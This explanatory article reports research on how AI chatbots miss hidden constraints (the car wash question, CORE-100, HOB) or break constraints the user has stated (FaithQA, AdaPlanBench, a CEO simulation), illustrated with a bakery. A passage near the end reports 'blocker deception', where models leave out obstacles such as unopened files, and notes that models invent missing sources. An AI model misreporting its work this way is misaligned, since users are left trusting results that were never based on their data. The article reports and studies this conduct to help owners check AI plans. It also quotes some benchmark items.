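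Tools handle calculation best. On Vals AI's test, the top score was 88% for questions about numbers, 73% for forms and filings, and 71% for audits, penalties and deciding which rulings apply. The harder questions depend on recognizing that a requirement exists. If a model misses the requirement, nothing prompts it to look it up or calculate anything.

DAPLab's testers leave part of each taxpayer's information out of the documents, and a simulated taxpayer reveals it only in reply to a specific question. A model that doesn't ask must leave a gap or invent the information. A business owner can make both less likely by giving the country and tax year at the start and asking the model which other facts the answer depends on.

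## The car wash question and other hidden constraints

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four leading chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, like the need for a refrigerated van for the bakery's custard tarts. The car wash question requires no arithmetic or specialist knowledge, so a missing fact can't explain the wrong answer.

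In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a service that gives developers access to many models. On the first run, 11 of the 53 recommended driving. Over ten further runs, only five recommended driving every time, and 33 never did. The usual argument for walking was that it is easier and saves fuel over such a short distance, which is good advice for someone who only wants to get there. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% chose driving.

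### Why "drive" proves little

A model can recommend driving without having worked out that the car has to be at the car wash. In Wunderlich's first run, two Perplexity models chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. When Wunderlich ran one of them, Sonar, ten more times, it made much the same argument but recommended walking every time.

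A model may also just default to the more cautious option. A model that always recommended driving would answer the car wash question correctly every time, but it would also tell someone to drive to the shop next door to pick up a gift card.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, deal with this by asking each question in two versions. The *active* version contains the hidden constraint. The *removed* version changes a fact so that the constraint no longer applies and the easier option becomes the better one. They then count how often a model picks the cautious option, the one the constraint calls for. Write p_A for that share in the active version and p_R for the share in the removed version. A model's *selectivity* is the difference:

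S = p_A − p_R

In the revised version of the paper, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of its answers when the constraint applied and in 31% when it didn't. So S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Li and colleagues convert this into a *balanced accuracy*:

(1 + S)/2 = (1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.805

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, here 92% and 69%. A model that always chose the cautious option would have p_A = p_R = 1, which gives a selectivity of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

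### How distance competes with the goal

Li and colleagues first studied the car wash question on seven open models, which researchers can run on their own computers. They compared the probability each model gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its next word, using six phrasings of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability in every phrasing. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive". The odds in favour of "walk" were about a million to one for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, and about nine to one for Qwen3.5-27B.

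They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always to drive. A model that accounts for the goal of washing the car should therefore favour driving to the car wash equally at every distance.

None of the models behaved like that. Their preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to get coffee. Qwen3-32B, for example, began to favour driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for the coffee shop. The goal made every model more inclined to drive, but in most of them the distance still decided the answer. The curves for a petrol station and a tyre shop had the same shape.

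These scores measure a model's immediate preference, since it can't write anything before it answers. They may not match what the model would recommend in a full reply. GPT-OSS-20B still preferred walking to the coffee shop when it was 100 km away, but it seems unlikely to recommend that in a written answer.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Li and colleagues also reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. They replaced each phrase with one that meant the opposite and measured how far the answer moved. The revised version shows that the ratio depends heavily on the replacement. For Qwen3-4B, it is 8.7 with an opposite phrase, 3.1 with a blank and 2.0 with a vaguer phrase. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough sign that distance usually matters more.

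### Five kinds of hidden constraint

To test whether the problem went beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb such as "closer is better" or "cheaper is better". HOB has 500 prompts about transport, shopping, work, travel, health, home life and computers, and 14 models answered each one ten times. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the 142 prompts in which a rule of thumb conflicts with one of five kinds of constraint.

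| Kind of constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something has to be at the destination | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window matters | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the service doesn't offer what the user needs | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method can't do the job | A person can't carry a sofa home | 91.0% |
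| Validity: a precondition doesn't hold | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was clearly the hardest category, and models varied most on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of the presence questions correctly and Llama 4 Scout answered 29%, although Llama scored 96% on validity. One possible reason is that a question about a flat tyre has to mention the tyre, while the car wash question contains no hint that the car's location matters.

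Accuracy was also lower when the question suggested the wrong answer more strongly. On 19 scenarios with matched wording, accuracy was 84% when the misleading cue was weak and 70% when it was strong, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door".

HOB also included versions with the constraint removed, and 12 of the 14 models did worse on these than on the originals, which suggested that many right answers came from a general preference for caution. The March version described the results of the two exceptions, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, as "consistent with genuine reasoning". But a model that leans towards the easy option would also do well on versions where that option is right. Both models were among the weakest when the constraint applied, and *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), a follow-up study, classifies them as applying constraints too rarely.

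However, a model's answers in HOB might have changed for reasons unrelated to the constraint, because the removed versions differed in other ways too. One of them replaces washing the car before a road trip with collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, which changes the errand as well as the constraint. The two versions also differed in length by ten words on average.

### One hundred matched pairs

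For the revised paper, Li and colleagues built a stricter test called CORE-100, in which the two versions of a question differ by one fact and their lengths differ by at most two words. Five people answered each version. A pair stayed in the test only if at least four of the five chose the intended option for each version and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed.

Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Some of the others failed because their constraint was debatable. One relied on a jewellery shop not replacing watch batteries, although many do. Another relied on household bleach being unsuitable for a swimming pool. In cases like these, advice that ignores the supposed constraint may still be good.

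Ten models each answered every question seven times in July 2026. The last two columns of the table show the number of scenarios in which a model's most common answer was the same for both versions. Choosing the cautious option both times is *over-activation*, or acting as if a constraint applied when it doesn't. Choosing the easy option both times means the model missed the constraint.

| | p_A | p_R | S | Cautious both times | Easy both times |
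|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 19 | 14 |
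| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – | – |

Every model over-activated more often than it missed a constraint. A test with only active questions would have hidden this and ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 got every active question right in all seven attempts but came fourth on selectivity because it was often cautious without reason. GPT-5.4 beat Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on the active questions but fell behind both on selectivity.

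The human raters' selectivity of 0.867 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.93, well above GPT-5.4's 0.805 and close to the best model's. The comparison is approximate because the human figures include scenarios that Li and colleagues later rewrote or dropped. People would score higher on the final 100, since the raters' agreement determined which pairs were kept.

Presence was again the hardest kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers to active questions about presence and in 100% of its answers about the other four kinds, so its average of 92% obscures the weakness on presence.

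CORE-100 asks for a choice between two options, so simple software can read the answer. HOB used another model to mark written replies, and a marking model can over-activate too. Li and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 mark a sample of CORE-100 answers to questions from which they had removed the constraint. When the marking notes still described the constraint, GPT-5.4 agreed with the software on only 25 of 120 answers. With neutral notes, it agreed on all 120.

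### The same test for a bakery

This example pair is not from CORE-100. A bakery has 200 custard tarts to deliver in July, and they will spend ten hours in a van. An ordinary van costs £60 for the day and a refrigerated van costs £140. Which should the bakery hire? The removed version only changes "custard" to "jam".

Custard spoils in a warm van, so the custard delivery needs refrigeration. Jam tarts keep well enough without it, so the cheaper van is better for them. Suppose a chatbot recommends the refrigerated van in nine out of ten answers about custard and six out of ten about jam tarts. Its selectivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and its balanced accuracy is 0.65. An owner who asked only about custard would find the chatbot right 90% of the time.

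Over-activation wastes £80 on each delivery of jam tarts, or £4,160 a year if deliveries are weekly. Missing the constraint spoils 200 tarts and could make customers ill. Balanced accuracy gives these errors equal weight, but the owner might reasonably prefer a model that is sometimes too cautious about food. The same caution would be more of a nuisance if a chatbot recommended a lawyer for every routine order.

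An owner can run this kind of check without special tools by asking both versions of the question several times in fresh conversations. If the recommendation stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the need for cooling, whatever reason the model gives.

### Prompts that ask for preconditions

Early results suggested that better instructions could solve the problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. When Jo told it to work through the situation, task, action and result first, it was right 85% of the time. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%.

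The gain depended on what else was in the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, tested the same framework on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework worked in all 100 runs when it was the only instruction. When it was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it worked in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other. Both studies used a single question whose answer was always "drive", so an instruction that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have appeared to work every time.

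The March version of *The Model Says Walk* reported two remedies that worked on HOB, a much larger set of questions. A small hint, such as emphasising "my car", raised average accuracy by 15 percentage points. Instructing models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 88.0% and Llama 4 Scout's from 70.3% to 79.3%, but did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the project's results page, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, the researchers recommended this instruction as "a practical, zero-cost intervention for deployed systems".

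Those averages covered all 500 HOB prompts, including the ones without a constraint. The revised paper separates them, and counts a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right:

| Change from listing conditions, in percentage points | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +9.0 | +10.6 | +12.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +6.6 | −9.9 | +29.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.4 |

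The instruction improved Llama's overall performance, but only because Llama got better at recognising when an errand had no hidden constraint. Llama got worse at spotting hidden constraints when they existed, even though the instruction was meant to help with this.

Li and colleagues then tested three instructions on CORE-100 with four models, for twelve comparisons in total. The instructions told the model to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Even if none of them had any effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 46% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. Li and colleagues therefore chose the comparisons in advance and used a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

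Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, the only comparison to pass the stricter threshold. The same instruction seemed to lower GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.06, but that result did not pass. Listing conditions, the remedy from March, didn't reliably improve any of the four models. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on active questions by less than half a point and its unnecessary caution by about five points.

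Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things. In the bakery example, an instruction that made the chatbot recommend refrigeration more often would improve its answers about custard and worsen its answers about jam. A test with only custard questions would show a gain, while selectivity would stay the same or fall. The opposite happened with Llama, where a gain on the removed questions hid a loss on the active ones.

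This doesn't explain GPT-5.4, which improved on both halves of HOB. The most likely explanation is that HOB's looser pairs, written replies and model-based marking made it easier for an instruction to help. GPT-5.4 could also have improved on CORE-100, where it got more than half of the presence answers wrong, but listing the conditions barely changed its score there.

The benefit of hints also shrank under stricter testing. In CORE-100, a third version of each question states the prerequisite outright, and a fourth adds a clause of the same length that doesn't. Stating the prerequisite raised accuracy by about 6 points on average compared with the other clause. The gain was 16 points for Llama and almost nothing for the models that already did well. An owner also has to know about a constraint to mention it, and the constraints that cause trouble are often the ones the owner hasn't thought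 of. (Constraints that the user does write down have their own problems, which the next section covers.)

Asking for a list of preconditions may still be worthwhile, because a person can check the plan against it even if the model didn't. For example, an owner who sees "the tarts stay cold" on the list can check whether the plan provides for that. Li and colleagues measured only the model's final choice, so their results don't show whether this helps.

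### Models that know about the constraint

Other research suggests that models often have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then chose walking.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that were impossible as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests included numbers that made them look like calculation problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 55% of its answers. GLM-5.1 avoided it in 27%, but in another 44% it noticed the problem and carried on anyway.

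Wu and colleagues took answers of that second kind from four models and asked the models about the physical fact without the task. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Failures were more common when a request contained more numbers, which is a bad sign for business questions because they usually include prices, quantities and dates.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* looks for knowledge of the constraint inside two open models. In Qwen3-14B, the researchers copied some internal numbers from a prompt that stated the constraint into one where the model had missed it. This moved the model strongly towards the right answer and had little effect on questions without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, a simple classifier could detect the constraint from the internal numbers with 88% accuracy, but copying them hardly changed the answer. Retrieval is unlikely to help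 in such cases, because the model already has the information that a document would supply.

Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether a task was feasible greatly improved the results of the two models they tried it on. This seems to conflict with CORE-100, but every request Wu and colleagues used contained a trap, so it's unclear whether the instruction also made the models object to feasible tasks. They also chose requests that a strong model had failed, because they wanted to expose weaknesses, not estimate how common they are.

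### Newer models and more time to reason

Some people think the problem largely disappears when a model has time to reason. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay argues that models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" mode switched off, and that spending more tokens on the question makes the right answer more likely.

Wunderlich's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. On CORE-100, DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning, came second, ahead of several newer models. Telling models to think step by step made no reliable difference there, but that instruction is a weak substitute for a longer reasoning budget, and Li and colleagues did not vary the budget.

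The clearest evidence for Hay's view comes from *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), which tests models on planning problems with fixed constraints, written in Bangla. Switching on thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 31% to 80%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98.7%. Without thinking, Qwen labelled 47% of the problems impossible when only 26% were. With thinking, it rarely labelled a solvable problem impossible, so in this test reasoning reduced excessive caution as well as bad plans.

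Late-2026 models also do well on simple questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged about 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images.

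That is encouraging for written advice, but only seven of the 136 groups test common sense or the practical intent behind a request. The scores also don't separate missed constraints from needless caution. A model released since July could therefore be much better than GPT-5.4 at hidden constraints but still have poor selectivity. The original question isn't a good test of this either, because models have learned it from the internet, according to Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist. Even so, *I want to wash my car*, from Opper, logs one session in which GPT-5.5 recommended walking and another in which it recommended driving.

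### From two options to a whole plan

CORE-100 tests everyday choices. Its 22 raters were trained annotators, and no experts checked the few questions that touch on medicine, law, finance or licensing. Each instruction was tested in only one wording, on four models, so a different wording might work better. None of the figures estimates how often a business plan leaves out something essential.

The two-option format probably makes the task easier than real advice in one respect. When one option is a refrigerated van, the question already mentions cooling, and the model only has to decide whether it matters. The bakery's owner asked for a complete delivery plan without mentioning vans, so the model had to consider refrigeration without being prompted.

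## Plans that break constraints the user has stated

The bakery's owner wrote that the oven was already full, but the plan still scheduled 400 extra items a day. A model should handle a stated constraint like this more easily than an unstated one, such as refrigeration, because the condition is in the text it is given. It can still overlook the constraint when the request contains many other conditions, when the user states conditions over several turns, or when the usual answer to the question breaks one.

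### Many conditions at once

Each condition the user adds is another chance for the model to fail, as is each added claim in a long answer. If a model keeps each condition 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will keep all of them in 81% of plans with four conditions but only 54% of plans with twelve.

Hao and colleagues built a test called FaithQA to study intent hallucination, their name for answers that drop or alter part of a request. In half of the test, models must write stories, poems and lists of facts that meet several conditions, and an answer counts as perfect only if it meets them all. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, wrote perfect stories 53% of the time with up to four conditions and 22% of the time with more. If the harder stories had twice as many conditions, each as easy to meet as before, the rate would fall to about 28% (0.53 × 0.53). Most of the drop could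 therefore come from the number of conditions, without any single condition becoming harder to meet.

The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. Across seven models and three subjects, the models gave fewer perfect answers to questions with more conditions in 16 of 21 comparisons. But Hao and colleagues also wrote these questions about less familiar topics, so some of the extra errors may come from missing knowledge. Llama 3 70B did better on the culture questions with more conditions, with 66% perfect answers against 48%. All seven models are old, and current ones probably meet more of the conditions.

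### When the usual answer breaks a condition

One FaithQA question asks for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o began its list with Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was originally from Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Magellan also fails a second condition, because he died before completing the voyage. Another question asks for festivals celebrated only in England. GPT-4o offered Midsummer, "despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia and Baltic States".

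In both answers the model stated the fact that ruled out its choice, then made the choice anyway. Hao and colleagues found that this tended to happen with famous subjects. For example, Magellan's name is a likely continuation of "circumnavigated the globe" even when the question excludes him. The researchers suspect that models state the excluding fact because they are trained to explain their reasoning. They reached these conclusions by reading examples and didn't count how often this happens.

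A business plan can acknowledge a constraint and then break it, as in "Although the oven is currently at capacity, the bakery can build up to 400 extra items a day". Sentences that begin with "although" or "despite" are therefore worth checking, because they may show where the plan contradicts the request.

### Conditions revealed over a conversation

People rarely list every condition at the start. They see a plan, object to something in it and ask for another. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit.

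Each task has a secret list of constraints. *World constraints* concern what is available, such as "there is no iron at home". *User constraints* are preferences, such as a worry about tools that generate high heat. The researchers had several models propose plans for each task, then based the constraints on the tools in those plans. The lists therefore block the obvious solutions, but the researchers left at least one known solution to every task. In the main version, a task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

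The model proposes a plan without seeing the list of constraints. Other models check the plan, and a simulated user tells the model which constraints the plan broke, but not the others on the list. The model then tries again. A plan is *valid* if it breaks no constraint on the list, including those the user hasn't revealed. The conversation ends when the model produces a valid plan, when it runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row break only constraints the user has already revealed.

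A valid plan may still not work, so three more AI judges rate it from 1 to 5 on whether the tools would be in the house, whether they would have the intended effect, whether the plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. *Accuracy* is the share of tasks that end with a valid plan averaging at least 4 on each rating.

The table covers eight of the ten models. Its last two columns show how often per task a model broke a constraint the user had already pointed out.

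| Model | Valid plans | Accuracy | Repeats, world | Repeats, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 68% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85% | 62% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 43% | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 68% | 42% | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77% | 36% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 35% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 29% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

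The clearest evidence about stated constraints comes from repeated violations, where a model breaks a constraint it has already been told about. Using an iron in the first plan is not a mistake if nobody has said that there isn't one, but using it again after being told is. Across all ten models, tasks lasted about five and a half turns on average, with 0.30 repeated violations of world constraints and 0.50 of user constraints per task. About 18% of tasks ended without a valid plan.

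When Liu and colleagues tested each kind of constraint separately, the models did worse with users' preferences than with missing tools. The researchers suggest that this is because a preference usually rules out more options. For example, having no iron excludes only that tool, but an aversion to high heat also excludes a steamer and a hairdryer, which the model has to infer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more valid plans than any other model, yet only 35% of its tasks ended with a plan that was both valid and good enough. For example, a plan for removing creases from a suit can respect a ban on heat but leave the suit creased. Across the ten models, the judges' lowest average rating was 3.7, for whether the plan would achieve its goal. Counting broken constraints would miss this problem, because attempting less is often the easiest way to avoid breaking any.

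The most accurate models also ran into more new constraints per turn. Liu and colleagues think this may be because those models are more likely to try a different plan than to adjust the one the user has just rejected. That explanation is tentative because the study covered ten models, three of them from the GPT-5 family.

AdaPlanBench uses household tasks, and its constraints are simpler than most business ones. For example, a bank's lending conditions can't be expressed as a list of forbidden tools. The judges are AI models, although human annotators mostly agreed with their quality ratings. None of the models tested is among the newest, so the exact rates are less informative than the difference between keeping constraints and producing a plan that works.

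### Models as chief executives

Models did better at respecting stated constraints in a test closer to business. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model plays the chief executive of an invented company with three to five business units and decides how much capital to move between them. The prompt contains the company's finances, its past decisions and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing.

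It also lists hard limits: the most capital the model can move in total, a minimum and maximum share for each unit, and any units whose capital is locked. A program checks by arithmetic that the plan meets these limits and that the total taken from some units equals the total given to others. A plan that fails any check gets zero for validity.

Of the 65 plans, 60 passed. All five models scored highest on validity, one of four scored dimensions, with averages from 79 to 93 out of 100. The weakest dimension was boldness, meaning whether the amount moved suited the company's situation, with averages from 58 to 70. The most common fault, found in 21 plans, was moving too little.

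The boldness score depends on how bold its designers thought a plan should be. They drew on management research that favours large reallocations, and they penalised overly cautious plans for companies that needed major change more heavily than overly bold plans for other companies. An owner who thinks a struggling company should conserve cash might score some of the "timid" plans higher.

The test also has only 13 scenarios, and each model attempted each one once, so another run could change the ranking. The five models are small or old, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS-20B. The overall scores don't match the stated formula, which is a plain average of the four dimensions. For GPT-OSS-20B that average is 78.5, but the published score is 71.9. The formula would put GPT-OSS-20B narrowly ahead of Gemma 4, which is first in the published ranking. The pattern across dimensions is more convincing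 than the ranking because it is the same for every model.

### Limits in numbers and conditions in prose

A model could score high on validity and still break a condition in the prompt, because the program checked only the listed limits. In one scenario, a company had about eight months of cash left and debts of 3.1 times its annual earnings. The finance chief warned that a large shift of capital could trigger a review under the company's loan terms. The technology chief said that Unit C, a growing platform business, couldn't absorb more than six percentage points without new infrastructure. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25%.

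Dai and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan moved 21%, exceeding both the finance chief's threshold and Unit C's capacity. The program scored the plan 54 for putting capital in the wrong place but didn't mark it invalid. Gemma's plan moved 14% and scored 82, but it may also have broken the six-point condition, because its summary lists only Unit C as a destination.

Several differences probably make the listed limits easier to keep than the advisers' warnings. A model can compare a 15% cap directly with the plan's total. "Large shifts risk a review" has no number, and the warning about Unit C has a number but also an exception. Both warnings also come from advisers who disagree with a colleague, so a model can treat them as opinions to weigh instead of conditions to meet.

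Other results also suggest that models follow limits stated as numbers more reliably than other limits. In FaithQA, models broke conditions about place, time and quantity less often than conditions about who or what the answer should concern. They did struggle with exact word counts, but that may be because they process text in tokens. In AdaPlanBench, models had more trouble with the broader user constraints than with the named missing tools. None of these tests stated the same limit both with and without a number, so the advantage of numbers is an inference.

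An owner can act on this with little effort by writing "Extra items the oven can bake per day: 0" instead of "The oven already runs at full capacity," which leaves the model to work out what follows for wholesale. The number makes the conflict with a schedule of 400 hard to miss, both for the model and for anyone reading the plan.

### Obstacles and findings that the answer leaves out

Sometimes a model can't meet a condition because something it needs is missing. The second half of FaithQA tests this by asking models to compare three articles while supplying only two. GPT-4o handled 12% of one set of these comparisons perfectly. The models often invented the third article. Sometimes they called it hypothetical and then based their conclusions on it.

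Newer models can still fail to report such problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced it, which suggests that it is worth asking a model to report anything it couldn't open or finish.

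Suppose the bakery's owner attaches a spreadsheet of oven hours and the file doesn't open. Reporting the error would delay the owner by a minute. If the model instead uses typical figures for a small bakery, it produces a plan that ignores the actual oven hours, while the owner believes the model has read them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a related weakness when it gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they relied on their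 first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

A report can include every section the client asked for and still give too little emphasis to the most important result. Such a missed finding is harder to catch than a broken constraint. The client can find a broken constraint by checking the report against the request, but would have to know the underlying material to notice what the report should have emphasised.

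### Checking a plan against a list

The obvious safeguard is for the owner to list the conditions, give the model the whole list with every request, and check each new plan against every item. The owner already knows these conditions, whereas the instruction in the car wash research asked the model to work them out itself.

In AdaPlanBench, Liu and colleagues tested whether models lose track of earlier constraints by adding all those revealed so far to the input at every turn. The share of valid plans typically rose by 5% to 15%, so losing track was part of the problem. But accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models. The list helped them avoid forbidden tools but did little to help them find a plan that worked. A list for a business plan should therefore include the goal, such as the number of items the cafés need each day, as well as the limits.

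In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took plans that broke no constraints but weren't good enough, told the model which quality they lacked and let it revise them up to six times. The revisions raised accuracy by around 10%. But the share of valid plans fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones, because the revisions broke constraints that the earlier plans had met. The researchers suspect that models focus on the latest feedback.

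A model can break one constraint while revising a plan to meet another. Suppose a bakery owner tells a model that they have £2,000 a month for transport and make deliveries 22 days a month. The model first suggests hiring an ordinary van at £60 a day, or £1,320 a month. When the owner points out that custard tarts must stay cold, the model switches to a refrigerated van at £140 a day, which comes to £3,080 a month and exceeds the budget.

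| Condition | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extra items baked per day: 0 | 400, fails | 400, fails |
| Custard tarts stay cold | Ordinary van, fails | Refrigerated van, passes |
| Transport costs at most £2,000 a month | £1,320, passes | £3,080, fails |

The revision fixes the problem the owner complained about but breaks a constraint that the earlier plan met. An owner who checked only the tarts would approve a plan that is £1,080 a month over budget, so owners need to check every revision against the whole list of constraints.

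A spreadsheet can check the first and third lines, much as the program did for the simulated chief executives. A person or a model has to judge the second. It is risky to use the model that wrote the plan, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A separate model given the list and the plan, but not the conversation that produced the plan, might be less biased, although none of these experiments tested this on business plans.

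Judging conditions one by one seems to work better than judging an answer as a whole. Hao and colleagues compared two ways of having GPT-4o mark 1,000 answers out of 10. The average squared difference from human marks was 4.72 with a single overall judgement and 0.50 with a list of conditions. However, the comparison favours the list because the human markers also worked through conditions one at a time.

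Their scoring would be a poor way to approve a plan. It gives three points to each condition about subject, action, place or time, two to each about quantity or quality, and one to any other, then scales the total to 10. Suppose the bakery's request has three conditions worth three points each and two worth two points each, including the oven's capacity. A plan that meets every condition but exceeds the oven's capacity earns 11 of 13 points, or 8.5 out of 10, even though the bakery can't bake the order.

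## Seven models asked to choose a business strategy

Most of what an owner tells a chatbot about a business doesn't rule anything out the way the full oven does, but it should still affect the advice. A bakery whose customers cross town for its tarts probably needs a different strategy from one that sells plain rolls to a supermarket.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether models give different companies different advice. The models mostly recommended the same fashionable strategies regardless of the company, a tendency the researchers named "trendslop". Their article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, appeared in the management magazine *Harvard Business Review*.

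### Seven either-or choices

The researchers made each model choose between two options in seven common management dilemmas. The bakery examples in the table are not from the study.

| Choice | What it could mean for a bakery |
|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Try catering, or earn more from bread and tarts |
| Centralisation or decentralisation | The owner sets every shop's prices, or each manager does |
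| Short-term or long-term performance | Take the profit this year, or spend it on a second oven |
| Competition or collaboration | Win customers from the bakery across the road, or share a van with it |
| Radical or incremental innovation | Replace the counter with vending machines, or improve the tart recipe |
| Differentiation or commoditisation | Sell unusual tarts at a high price, or plain loaves more cheaply than anyone else |
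| Automation or augmentation | Buy a machine that replaces a baker, or one that helps the bakers make more |

The seven models were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5. The researchers accessed GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT is also an OpenAI product, so the seven models come from six companies. Each model's result is an average over 50 runs.

The models overwhelmingly recommended differentiation over commoditisation and consistently recommended augmentation over automation. Almost all favoured the long term, however urgent the company's problems were. Their recommendations differed substantially only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT strongly favoured exploration.

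Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the options as neutral, which is a questionable standard. Long-term investment may be the better choice for most companies, and an adviser who knows a company well should give it the same answer nearly every time. An average preference for one option is a fault only if it persists for companies that need the other. The researchers' later experiments are therefore more informative, because they changed the company.

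### Changing the prompt and the company

They ran two more sets of over 15,000 trials each, both using only ChatGPT. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, attributes the 15,000 trials to all seven models.

In one set of tests, the researchers varied the prompt by reversing the order of the options, telling ChatGPT that it was the manager, asking for the pros and cons, or promising it a reward for success. For differentiation and augmentation, none of these changes reduced the share of fashionable answers by 2% or more. For the other five choices, they generally moved the answers by 22%, either towards or away from the fashionable option.

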